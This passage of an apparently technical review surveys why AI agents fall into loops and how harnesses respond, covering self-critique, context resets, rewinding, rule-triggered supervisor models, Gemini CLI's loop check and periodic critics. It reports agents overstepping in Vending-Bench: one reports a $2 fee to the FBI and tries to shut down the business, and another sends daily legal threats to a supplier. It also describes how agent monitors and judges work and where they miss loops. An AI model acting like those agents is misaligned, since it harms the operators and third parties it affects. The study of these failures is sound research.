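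These gains show that a model can sometimes correct itself without outside feedback, but critique may not be the best use of the extra computation. Stav and colleagues compared one pass with two and didn't test whether a fresh attempt would have worked as well. A model can also change its answer without improving it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its clues in the word game Codenames, it replaced them in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

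When answers are hard to check, a critique may change little. *Illusions of reflection* tested eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on writing trick questions that had to meet a list of rules. When models retried without advice and failed again, 88.8% of those second failures repeated the original type of fault. When they used advice they had written themselves, the figure was 83.6% to 84.7%, depending on the kind of advice.

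### Errors in the model's own words

Self-critique may fail partly because models treat their own earlier text differently from someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the model's answer or in the user's message. The blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's own answer instead of the user's message, so a drop from 80% to 28% would be a blind spot of 65%. Across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%.

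This suggests that the models could often correct the error but didn't start to do so. Tsui found that the typical example in ordinary training data contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while data from reasoning models contains dozens. However, planted errors make the problem look easier to fix than it is. When Tsui showed models their own naturally occurring mistakes as if they came from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

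An agent can respond differently to the same words depending on how they are labelled. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a wrong claim from an agent's reasoning and showed it again as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in memory. With the most effective label, the agent explicitly rejected the claim more often in all 12 combinations of model and subject, and the increase was statistically significant in most of them. For Llama 3.3 70B on mathematics, the rate rose from 0% to 86.7% when the claim appeared as a memory. Relabelling made errors more visible but did not improve the final answers, because the agents had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

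The result is partly encouraging for stored reflections, because it shows that models can challenge what they find in memory. By default, they adopted a wrong claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time, but a single instruction to trust the claim without checking it removed this resistance. A harness that presents old reflections as lessons to follow may have a similar effect, so it would be safer to present them as guesses about an earlier failure, alongside the current task.

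## Starting again with a cleared context: long game runs and conversation experiments

If the text in an agent's context is keeping it in a loop, the harness can remove that text with a *context reset*, which restarts the agent with its history deleted or replaced by something shorter. Developers use the term for several operations, each of which discards different information.

| Operation | What the agent keeps | What it loses |
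|---|---|---|
| Deleting the history | the task and its standing instructions | everything it has found out, including what failed |
| Replacing the history with a summary | whatever the summary mentions | exact results, the order of events and anything left out |
| Removing only the failed steps | the history up to the point where it went wrong | the failed attempt, along with any useful discoveries made during it |
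| Handing a state file to a fresh agent | whatever the old agent wrote down | everything else |

These operations change only the context. If the agent has deleted a file or sent an email, they don't undo that. Resetting the environment is a separate step, which Reflexion takes by restarting the game between attempts.

Routinely clearing history to save space makes loops more common. In tests by Chen and colleagues, dropping the oldest steps raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 65.3%, higher than the 57.3% with summaries. Summaries that also listed the actions already tried did little better, and 52.0% to 62.7% of runs still looped. But clearing the context could still help an agent that is already stuck.

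### Gemini's Pokémon runs

In 2025 Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue from beginning to end. Google describes two of these runs in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The model read the Game Boy screen poorly, so Zhang's harness took information from the game's memory and passed it to the model as text.

Every 100 turns, the harness cleared the recorded actions and replaced them with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the existing summaries again. Ordinary code also kept a map, separate from the summaries, of every explored tile and how often the player had visited it. The map works like a state file, except that the model can't write mistaken beliefs into it. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* describes a similar setup for Claude, with periodic summaries and a second model that criticises the first.

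When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this anecdotal and did not report how many loops occurred at different context lengths. A stuck agent also keeps adding to its history, so the loops could have partly caused the long context.

The report also describes "context poisoning", in which false information gets into the agent's goals and summaries. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini concluded several times that it needed the TEA and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

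Clearing the actions every 100 turns didn't solve this problem because the goals and summaries remained in the context. Deleting those as well might not have worked, because the false belief came from the model's training and a fresh copy could have had it too. For the second run, Zhang prompted the model to play as someone new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Google reports that this seemed to prevent several such mistakes but may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge.

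The first run took 813 hours and the second took 406.5. Zhang kept changing the harness during the first run and used a newer version of the model in the second, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of any one remedy.

Gemini sometimes got unstuck without a reset. On one road, it landed on a tile it couldn't leave because the harness entered button presses too slowly. It spent four hours trying to walk away, use an escape rope or dig its way out before it thought of flying to another town. Deleting the history during those four hours could have made it try the rope again.

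The main agent could also hand a puzzle to another copy of Gemini with a more specialised prompt. The main agent repeatedly got trapped in one maze where the exit looked close but could be reached only by a long detour. The copy solved it on its first try. Receiving the map without the main agent's long record of play may have helped, but the copy was also prompted to simulate a path-finding algorithm.

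*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports on more recent game-playing agents, built on coding assistants that summarise their own history. Even with these summaries, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. The researchers began restarting the session every hour. Five minutes before each restart, the harness prompted the agent to update memory files that the next session could read. The researchers found that this helped but give no measurements.

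Newer models can still get stuck early in Pokémon Blue. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok 4.6 reached the first of the game's eight badges, but Kimi K3 stalled earlier, around when the player receives the Pokédex.

### Do agents break down when the context fills up?

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested this with a simulated vending-machine business. The agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order goods by email, set prices and restock the machine. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could save notes in three databases.

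On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its history reached the limit, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before that point. Across nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the history reached the limit was only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length alone can't explain the breakdowns.

The correlation is weak evidence for this, because it depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111. The correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. That doesn't show that a full memory causes breakdowns, either, because a model that takes fewer actions per simulated day will both fill its memory and stop selling on a later day.

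A better test is to vary how much of its history the agent can see. In a comparison of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini did worse with more history, but its performance also declined over time with only 10,000. This suggests that a long context can hurt performance, but that agents also break down without one. Each setting had only five runs, and all the models are now far out of date.

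Many of the breakdowns began with a false belief about a delivery. The agent received an email with an expected arrival date and assumed on the morning of that day that the goods had come. They arrived later in the day, so its attempt to restock failed. Checking again would have solved the problem. Instead, one Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent decided that the business had failed, tried to close it, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. An o3-mini agent with the same false belief later began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

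Dropping the oldest text is a poor way to end such a loop, because it first removes what the agent knew before the loop began and leaves the repeated messages in the context. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did recover, more than 800 messages after it had declared the business a failure, because it found evidence against its false belief. It reread a delivery email and noticed that the supplier had sent the email after the failed attempt to restock.

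### Summaries that carry a mistake forward

Another agent in *Vending-Bench*, running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier legal threats every day, shortening its deadline for a refund from 30 days to one second.

The harness in that experiment didn't write summaries, but suppose it had replaced the history with this one: "The supplier charged us and did not deliver. Refund requested, no satisfactory reply. Next step: final notice." This reset would make the loop harder to escape, because the fresh agent would treat the false belief as an established fact. With no record that the storage check came too early, it would have no reason to look again and would send the next threat.

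A better summary would separate observations from conclusions: "The supplier's email gave 12 February as the delivery date. The storage was empty that morning. I have not checked it since." An agent that reads this is much more likely to check the storage.

The instructions around the notes matter too. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) includes the prompt that its agent receives after a reset. The harness clears the history, inserts the agent's working memory and a checkpoint, and adds an instruction to trust the memory and continue without repeating completed work. This saves effort when the memory is right, but if the memory wrongly records that the supplier never delivered, the instruction discourages the agent from checking for the delivery, much as the instruction to trust a claim discouraged checking in *The Self-Correction Illusion*.

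Agents can also go wrong after a summary when nobody has planted a false belief. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied this in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that the agent operates through commands. They took 590 points at which the harness had summarised the history, and let the agent continue from each for up to five actions with either the recent steps word for word or the summary. They restored the apps to the same state before each continuation. With the summary, the agent's first action was blocked or caused an error more often, by 0.108 per continuation, or about one extra failure for every nine continuations. The agent also repeated earlier calls more often, especially from the second action on.

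Agents working from a summary of their history had trouble recognising that they were finished. At points where the original run was about to end, the agent stopped in 44.6% of samples when given a summary of up to 2,000 tokens, 66.6% when given the full history, and 77.2% when the harness had dropped older steps without summarising them. An agent that doesn't realise it has finished may keep checking or redoing its work.

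With budgets of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, dropping the oldest steps worked as well as summarising them, or slightly better. But with the tightest budget, the agent completed 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% without. Deletion suits AppWorld because the agent can usually look up a lost fact again. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) later found that most summaries cause mild extra work, and a few cause most of the severe damage. Checking summaries for serious errors might therefore help more than making them all slightly longer.

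### Starting a new conversation

The clearest evidence that old text can worsen a model's performance comes from conversation experiments. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks with complete instructions and split each instruction into pieces. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o mini, revealed at most one piece per turn. The model could attempt an answer at any turn, and the conversation ended as soon as an answer was correct.

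The table gives the average success rate on four kinds of task: programming, database queries, tool commands and school mathematics.

| How the model received the instructions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, original wording | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| All at once, as a list of the pieces | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece per turn | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces | 65.3% | 61.8% |
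| One piece per turn, then everything restated at the end | 76.6% | 66.5% |

The list contains the same pieces as the conversation, so rewording explains little of the drop. Laban and colleagues found that the models answered too early, made assumptions about missing details, and then relied too much on their own wrong answers.

The earlier turns still matter even when everything is restated at the end. GPT-4o then has all the information and one more attempt than in the ordinary conversation, but it still scored 14 points lower than it did with the list in a new conversation. The difference is larger for the conversations that had failed. GPT-4o failed 40.9% of the ordinary conversations, and the restatement rescued about 43% of those. With the list alone it failed only 9.1% of the time, so even if all of those failures fell on tasks it had also failed in the ordinary conversation, a new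 conversation would have rescued at least 78%.

Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. This should also help with an agent that keeps building on its own failed attempt. But consolidation was unusually easy in the experiment, because everything important came from the user and the researchers could restate it perfectly. An agent learns most of what it needs from its own actions, and someone has to decide which of those findings are true. Unlike a chat model's wrong answer, an agent's wrong action may also have broken something outside the conversation.

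The effect also depends on the task. When the models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, they did about as well as when they got the whole document at once. A mistake in one part didn't affect the next. An agent that processes 50 separate invoices may likewise gain less from a reset than one that keeps revising a single program.

The exact figures are also out of date. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in such conversations from 44.7% to 71.7%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeated the test with models that could retrieve documents. Performance still fell over several turns, but at least one model stayed close to its single-turn level.

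*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) compares ways of undoing the influence of a conversation that had pushed a model towards a false claim. Adding another instruction often failed while the conversation stayed in the context. Deleting or truncating the conversation restored the model's normal answers in all 14 test pairs. Replacing it with a neutral summary worked in 11, and rebuilding the factual state worked in 12. Deletion removes a bad influence most reliably, but unlike an agent halfway through a task, the model in these tests had nothing it needed to remember.

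### Continuing or rewinding from the same stuck state

A fair test of resets takes an agent that is already stuck, resets one copy, and lets another continue. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.4 on long engineering tasks. Each task had a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only about the first requirement it hadn't met. The agent counted as stuck when it failed on the same requirement in five submissions in a row.

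AgentRewind saves the context and the files before each model decision. The agent can choose an earlier point to return to and write a note about what it has learned. The harness then restores the files and the history from that point and adds the note. This removes only the failed steps, but it is more than a context reset because it also resets the files.

Zhuang and colleagues copied 50 stuck runs and gave both copies the same message, which pointed out the repeated failure and asked for a different approach. The task was completed by 8% of the agents that continued and 30% of those that could rewind, so asking an agent to change course was rarely enough by itself. Some of the gain may come from the rewinding agents doing more work, because the runs had no step limit.

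To separate the parts of the method, Zhuang and colleagues removed one at a time and ran all 82 tasks from the start.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the history but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the history | 65.9% |
| Restores both but adds no note | 51.2% |

Restoring the history alone did worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the agent's history then showed an untouched project while the files still contained its earlier changes. Restoring only the files brought little or no gain, since the difference of 3.7 percentage points is just three tasks. The failed attempt was still in the context, where it could influence the next one.

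The version without a note shows the danger of deleting everything. In one task, the agent had to repair a software library for astronomy and then list a set of image files, including six that were damaged on purpose and had to stay that way. It repaired the library correctly but then ran the listing program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six damaged files with valid ones. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before that command, keeping its repairs, and wrote a note that the wrong mode destroys the files. It then ran the program in the correct mode and met all ten requirements.

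If the harness had restored the same point without the note, the agent would have had the same files and history as when it chose the wrong mode, with no warning in either. Because the experiment had the model always take its most probable output, it would very probably have chosen the wrong mode again. It could have rewound and overwritten the files any number of times, and each attempt would have looked to the agent like the first. A detector that reads only the agent's current history would miss this loop, so the harness needs its own record of earlier attempts.

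Restarting the whole task, even with notes, caused a different problem because it discarded finished work. In the astronomy task, the agent restarted 26 times. Each restart brought back the damaged files and erased the finished repairs, and each time the agent got something else wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, restarting with notes completed 70.8% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 83.1% for AgentRewind. Going back only as far as the mistake preserves correct work, if the agent can tell where the mistake was.

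AgentRewind can restore only the files in the agent's workspace. If the agent sent an email or changed an outside database during the failed steps, the rewind doesn't undo that action but does remove it from the agent's history. Unless the note mentions the email, the agent may send it again.

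## A supervisor model called in by rules: SupervisorAgent on GAIA

*Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SupervisorAgent, a system that uses ordinary code to pick out suspicious steps and calls a model only for those. A fixed rule can count five identical actions, but the count doesn't show whether the agent is stuck or working through a long list. A *judge*, a model call that reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent is stuck or finished, can often tell the difference, but running one after every step is expensive. SupervisorAgent's model can also write advice into the agent's context, which makes it a *critic* as well as a judge.

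SupervisorAgent is designed for systems in which several agents share a task. The main tests used Smolagent, an open-source framework. In those tests, a manager agent gives subtasks to other agents, such as one that searches the web, and the filter checks every step any agent takes.

### What triggers a review

The filter checks four conditions in order and acts on the first one that applies:

1. An agent has sent its final report to the manager.
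2. The step produced an error.
3. The agent may be working inefficiently. Either its last few tool calls are identical, or its step count has reached a multiple of a set number.
4. The observation is longer than 3,000 characters.

If none of these applies, the step goes through without a model call. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools, the filter flags five identical calls in a row and requests a review every eight steps. On HumanEval, it also flags five identical calls but requests a review every six steps. On the other four benchmarks, it flags three identical calls and requests a review every four steps.

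The regular review can catch loops that exact matching misses. If the agent in the OpenHands trace had kept guessing function names, SupervisorAgent's model would have reviewed the run at the eighth step and could have recognised the guesses as one failing approach.

Because the filter checks for errors before it checks for loops, it never flags a loop in which an agent repeats a call that fails every time. The supervisor still receives the agent's recent actions and may detect the repetition, but its instructions are about debugging the latest error.

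### What the supervisor sees and can do

The supervisor receives the overall task, the agent's subtask, a record of the agent's recent actions and a summary of its latest step. When the filter suspects inefficiency, the harness adds a record of all the agents' actions, so the supervisor can see whether another agent has already tried the same thing.

| Trigger | Permitted responses |
|---|---|
| Error | give advice, correct the observation, or have another agent verify a fact |
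| Possible inefficiency | give advice, or approve the behaviour |
| Final report or long observation | replace it with a shorter version |

The harness adds any advice from the supervisor to the end of the latest observation. A corrected or shortened observation replaces the original, so the agent never sees what the supervisor removed.

Lin and colleagues limit the supervisor to two pieces of advice per subtask, because it could otherwise keep advising an agent that doesn't respond. They acknowledge that advice sometimes fails to break a loop, so the harness still needs a budget for agents that ignore both pieces of advice.

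The supervisor can let useful repetition continue by approving it. The prompt describes the filter's alarm as a reason to check for a problem, not as proof of one. The supervisor first has to work out what the agent is trying to do, whether each step brings new information and how close the agent is to finishing. It then weighs letting the agent finish against interrupting it and having it try another approach.

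The supervisor should approve if the agent is making clear progress and is almost done. It should give advice if the agent keeps getting the same observation, or if another method would be far more efficient and the agent isn't close to finishing. The prompt doesn't cover the case where an agent is making steady progress but is still far from finishing, and no better method is available.

### Paging through a blog

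One of the hardest GAIA questions comes with a photo of dogs wearing harnesses. The agent has to identify the harness brand, find a story posted on the company's website on 8 December 2022, and name the meat mentioned in it.

With SupervisorAgent, the search agent began going through the 82-page blog section on the website of Ruffwear, a maker of dog gear, by repeating the "page down" command. After the filter raised an alarm, the supervisor concluded that the agent was making no real progress and advised it to stop paging and search for the story by its date. At the next inefficiency alarm, the supervisor approved what the agent was doing. The agent found the story, which mentions bacon, and the supervisor cut the agent's final report from 47,902 characters to 1,438.

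The published log doesn't include a reason for the approval, but an example in the supervisor's prompt shows when approval makes sense. An agent is paging through a table to collect every row and has reached page 10 of 13. The command is the same as in the Ruffwear run, but this agent has only three pages left, and each contains rows it has to collect.

Because the harness resends the history at every step, the number of tokens processed grows faster than the number of pages. If each page adds d tokens and nothing else is in the history, going from page 10 to page 13 takes 36d tokens. Going from page 10 to page 82 takes 3,348d, which is 93 times as many tokens for 24 times as many pages.

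Lin and colleagues describe the loop rule in two ways, which would trigger a review at different points in this sequence. In their algorithm, the filter compares only the tool calls, so the fifth "page down" in a row triggers a review. Their written description also requires the observations to be identical. Each new page would then count as a change, and the review would come at the eighth step.

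The case is weak evidence that the advice made the run succeed. Without a supervisor, the search agents looked at the website of a different company, RC Pets, where they could not have found the story. They paged down ten times, then seven times through archived versions, then ran eight web searches before the system gave up. The supervised agent was already on the right website when the advice arrived, so identifying the right brand may have mattered more than the advice. The advice also closely follows sample advice in the supervisor's prompt to search the web instead of scrolling.

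### Results on GAIA

In the main test, the agents and the supervisor all ran on GPT-4.1. The table shows results for one attempt at each question, and the token counts include the supervisor's tokens.

| Questions | Success without supervisor | Success with supervisor | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.91% | 50.91% | −29.68% |
| Level 1 (easiest) | 62.26% | 62.26% | −13.48% |
| Level 2 | 53.49% | 51.16% | −34.64% |
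| Level 3 (hardest) | 19.23% | 26.92% | −29.23% |

The percentages correspond to 84 correct answers out of 165 in both conditions. The supervised system answered two fewer questions correctly at level 2 (44 instead of 46 out of 86) and two more at level 3 (7 instead of 5 out of 26). Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that supervision improves accuracy on harder questions or reduces it on easier ones.

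The token saving is more convincing, but its size is uncertain. Supervision saved 16.62% of tokens when the systems had two attempts per question and 26.45% when they had three. The often-quoted 29.68% is the largest of the three figures.

### How much of the saving comes from loop guidance

To separate the effects of the system's parts, Lin and colleagues removed one part at a time and reran all the questions. Without guidance, the average saving was about 31%, calculated from the results for the three levels because the overall average isn't legible.

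| Version | Questions answered correctly | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full SupervisorAgent | 50.91% | 29.7% |
| No guidance for inefficiency | 48.48% | about 31% |
| No error correction | 47.88% | 32.9% |
| No shortening of observations | 49.70% | 16.0% |

The system saved slightly more tokens on average without the loop guidance, probably because each review uses tokens and a redirected agent may go on to do more work. Shortening observations accounts for almost half of the saving, because an early cut keeps saving tokens for the rest of the run.

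Guidance may have improved the answers instead. Removing it lowered the score from 84 questions to 80. Lin and colleagues also tested the 30 questions that used the most tokens, ten from each level. The system answered 14 of these with guidance and 12 without, and it saved about half the tokens either way. Scores were higher with guidance in both comparisons, but the differences are too small to establish a benefit.

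The halving of token use on those 30 questions probably overstates the supervisor's effect. If Lin and colleagues chose the questions because the unsupervised system had used unusually many tokens on them, part of that use was due to chance, and a second run would probably have used fewer tokens even without a supervisor.

The experiment measures task success and resource use, but not how often agents looped. It also doesn't show how many alarms were real loops, how often the supervisor approved the repetition, or whether agents followed its advice or changed their next action. A supervisor that rarely encountered a loop could therefore have produced the same token saving.

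Shortening can remove useful information. Lin and colleagues found that apparent clutter, such as the structure of a web page or a sign that text had been cut off, can help the agent decide what to do, so they keep the lines that give a page's address and the agent's position on it. Without the position, an agent paging through a long document would find it harder to tell that it was moving.

### What the supervisor costs

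The agents' own token use fell by 40.49%, from about 528,000 tokens per question to 314,000. The supervisor used another 57,000, which reduced the saving to 29.68%. Supervision also raised the average time per question from 234 to 321 seconds, though a version that didn't shorten observations took 236.

Using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily lower the bill. Many of the saved tokens would have been old history, which costs about a tenth as much when it is cached, while the supervisor's calls contain more new text. If the supervisor's 57,000 tokens were all charged at full price, supervision would raise the bill once more than about 81% of the 214,000 tokens it saved would have come from the cache. The cached share in Kumar's simulation of coding agents was well above 81%. Web agents read more new material, so their share may be lower, but a developer should compare bills before adding a supervisor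 to save money.

The saving also depends on the system being supervised. AWorld, another multi-agent framework, has an optional agent that checks facts. On the 30 heaviest questions, replacing this agent with SupervisorAgent cut token use by 36.54%. But compared to AWorld without a checking agent, SupervisorAgent raised token use by 45%, while correct answers rose from 7 to 11. In AWorld, instructions require the agent to call the supervisor itself, so this result doesn't test the filter.

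### How reliable the judge is

A judge's alarms are more likely to be correct if it reviews only steps that a rule has already flagged. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of looping steps and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If only 5% of the steps it reviews are part of a loop, 30% of its alarms are correct. If a rule first selects steps of which half are part of a loop, 89% are correct. The real improvement would be smaller, because the healthy steps that the rule selects look repetitive and are harder to judge. SupervisorAgent's review every eight steps doesn't have this advantage, since reaching step eight isn't evidence of a loop.

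The agent's own account can also mislead a judge. SupervisorAgent reads a summary of the agent's reasoning and the subtask the manager wrote. If the manager had asked for the RC Pets story, the supervisor could have given sensible advice about searching for the wrong company. Its inefficiency prompt covers the agent's plan, progress and cost, but not whether the subtask is based on a mistake. The published prompts also contain only text, so the supervisor may have been unable to check the brand against the photo. An agent's report that it has searched thoroughly is therefore weak evidence, and a judge should compare it with the agent's actions and observations.

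Judges make many mistakes even when they can see the agent's actions. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had models score unfinished coding runs on criteria such as whether the agent had found the relevant code or recovered from an unproductive direction. In their training experiments, the judge's ranking of two attempts at the same task agreed with the final test results only about 60% to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

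Part of the problem was that the model that wrote the criteria usually chose useful ones but often gave too much weight to secondary behaviour. Adjusting only the weights raised agreement from 66.41% to 72.88% on 3,410 new pairs.

A judge that rewards visible effort could also favour longer runs, because they contain more searching and checking. This would be especially harmful in a loop monitor. Such a judge could rate as thorough the GPT-5.5 agent that took about 300 actions "verifying" an answer it already had.

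An unreliable judge can still be useful when its mistakes do little harm. Yao and colleagues used the judge's scores to decide which unfinished attempts to continue. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model, this solved 67.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Choosing one of eight attempts at random solved 58.6%, and always choosing a successful attempt when there was one solved 76.2%, so the judge captured about half of the possible gain. But it only had to rank attempts against one another, while a supervisor usually sees a single run and has to decide whether it is stuck.

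### The loop check in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, uses two models to check for loops. The *Gemini CLI configuration* assigns "loop-detection" to Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and cheap model, and "loop-detection-double-check" to the stronger Gemini 3 Pro. The names suggest that Pro confirms what Flash finds. Gemini CLI runs the model check periodically during long tasks and also has a fixed rule for repeated calls. Loop detection is on by default.

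Asking a second model to confirm each alarm should reduce false alarms at little extra cost, because the expensive model reads only the suspicious cases. If each model wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs and their errors were independent, both would flag only 0.25%. But requiring both to agree also means missing more real loops. If each model recognised 90% of them, both would recognise only 81%. Two Gemini models probably make some of the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller in practice.

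*Module loop_guard*, the documentation for another developer's loop detector, describes how Gemini CLI responds to identical calls. The first time the harness detects a loop, it adds a message encouraging the agent to step back and reconsider. If it detects the loop again, it stops the run. SupervisorAgent can give advice twice per subtask instead of once, but it cannot end the run.

According to Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026), since September 2025 a detected loop has opened a dialog in which the user can turn detection off for the rest of the session. This helps when the agent has a good reason to repeat itself, which the user may know more about than any judge. But SupervisorAgent's approval is much narrower, because it lets one stretch of behaviour continue and leaves the filter running. Once a user turns off detection in Gemini CLI, it won't detect the agent getting stuck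 on something else later in the session. Gemini CLI also has no default limit on turns per session, so a user who turns detection off should set one.

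## A critic model that comments every few steps: coding agents on SWE-bench Verified

A critic can also read the agent's run at fixed intervals, whether or not a rule has flagged anything. This can catch mistakes that involve no repetition and no error message, such as a careful fix to the wrong file, but it also adds comments to the context of agents that didn't need any. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on coding agents. The critic comments after every 5 or 10 steps, and its prompt limits it to broad guidance, so the agent still chooses every command and writes all the code.

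### What the critic reads and writes

At each review, the critic receives the task, the trajectory so far and its own earlier comments. If the text is too long, the harness cuts steps from the middle. The critic checks for 12 kinds of error. Some concern the task's requirements, such as repeating finished steps or not noticing that the work is done. Others concern reasoning, such as misunderstanding the problem or choosing the wrong tool. Others concern staying on course, such as drifting off the task or checking the work poorly.

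For each error it finds, the critic writes one sentence of evidence and one on how to recover. It then rates the run as on track, needing correction or needing critical intervention, and adds one or two sentences of overall guidance. The harness puts the critique into the agent's context.

The critic is instructed to assume that the agent is on track unless there is clear evidence of a problem, because needless comments can make an agent doubt itself and loop. It may give its most serious rating only when a bad edit has broken a source file or the agent has repeated an identical action at least three times. The critic may write that an approach looks wrong, but it may not suggest another one or point to a place in the code.

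After step 100 of 150, the harness adds a note to the critic's prompt with the number of steps used and a warning that unsubmitted work will be lost. The critic should then favour submitting, especially if the agent seems stuck in a loop. The agent is told about the limit only if the critic includes the warning in its comments.

A critic that runs on a schedule catches simple loops later than a rule does. Suppose the critic recognises a loop only after three identical commands, and loops start at random points between reviews. The agent will have run the command 5 times on average before the comment arrives if reviews come every 5 steps, and 7.5 times if they come every 10.

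### Training a small critic

Gandhi and colleagues first used Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, then trained two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to replace it. The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning. Opus critiqued two coding agents every five steps on 500 training tasks, and the small models learned to write the same critiques.

In the second stage, the small critic wrote ten critiques of the same point in a run. Opus picked the best and worst based on correctness and clarity, and training made the critic more likely to write critiques like the best one. Only the 4B model went through this stage.

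### Results for six agents

The main test used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and six agents, whose weights stayed fixed. Each pair of runs, one with a critic and one without, shared the same first 5 or 10 steps, so luck in those steps couldn't favour either run. A run counted as loop-free if the agent never gave the same command three steps in a row.

Each cell gives the share of tasks solved, then the share of loop-free runs.

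| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Best trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8%, 92.0% | 10.2%, 95.2% | 14.4%, 95.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0%, 95.0% | 20.2%, 97.8% | 26.2%, 98.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0%, 1.4% | 6.8%, 3.0% | 14.8%, 5.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6%, 54.8% | 29.8%, 67.2% | 37.6%, 70.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4%, 94.2% | 16.8%, 99.2% | 34.8%, 97.2% |
| o3-mini | 19.0%, 100.0% | 20.4%, 100.0% | 29.4%, 98.8% |

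The best trained critic for each of the six agents raised the share of solved tasks by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points, and all six gains are statistically significant. That critic was the 8B model for GLM-4.7-Flash and o3-mini, and the 4B model with both training stages for the other four agents. The gains are slightly overstated, because they come from the best critic for each agent and Gandhi and colleagues report whichever review interval did better. That selection is unlikely to account for gains of ten points or more.

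### Why loops and solved tasks can move apart

With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the untrained 4B critic raised the share of loop-free runs from 92.0% to 95.2%. After its first training stage, the critic instead lowered the share to 90.4%, but the agent solved 11.4% of tasks, compared with 10.2% with the untrained critic. The differences between the untrained and trained critic are 24 runs and 6 tasks out of 500, so chance may explain part of them.

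Other results in the test show more clearly that reducing loops and solving more tasks don't always go together. With Opus as its critic, Qwen3-32B solved three times as many tasks as it did alone, but its loop-free share barely changed, at 92.4%. o3-mini never looped without a critic, so its ten-point gain can't have come from breaking loops of this kind. For GPT-OSS-120B, the untrained critic removed most of the loops and got the agent to submit a patch in every run, but the agent edited the right file less often and solved 18 fewer tasks.

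The loop measure also counts a trajectory as looping if it contains a single run of three identical commands, even if the critic gets the agent out of the loop immediately afterwards. With a review every five steps, all three commands can fall between two reviews, so the critic may not have a chance to intervene before the loop counts. A critic could therefore shorten loops from 50 steps to 5 without changing the share of loop-free trajectories.

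This probably happened with GPT-OSS-20B. With its best critic, 94.4% of runs still contained a loop, but the number of solved tasks rose from 15 to 74. Only 28 runs had no loop, so the agent looped and recovered in at least 46 of the 74 successful runs. The length of each loop, or the agent's next action after each comment, would have better shown whether the critic helps a stuck agent.

### What the stronger critic costs

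With Opus as the critic, Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of tasks, up from 8.8% without a critic. The best small critic raised it to 14.4%, a gain less than a third as large. But Opus also raised the cost per task from $0.05 to $0.28, including the agent's tokens. With the 8B critic, the total was $0.03 to $0.04.

This comes to about 57 cents per solved task for the agent alone, $1.04 with Opus as the critic, and at most 29 cents with the 8B critic, with which the agent solved 13.8% of tasks. A small critic can lower the total cost because the agent needs fewer steps. With the 8B critic, Qwen3-Next-80B's cost fell from 8 cents to 3 cents a task, while the share of tasks it solved rose from 20.0% to 25.2%. The comparison doesn't include Opus working on the tasks by itself, so we can't tell whether the money is better spent on its advice or on its own attempts.

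### How good the advice is

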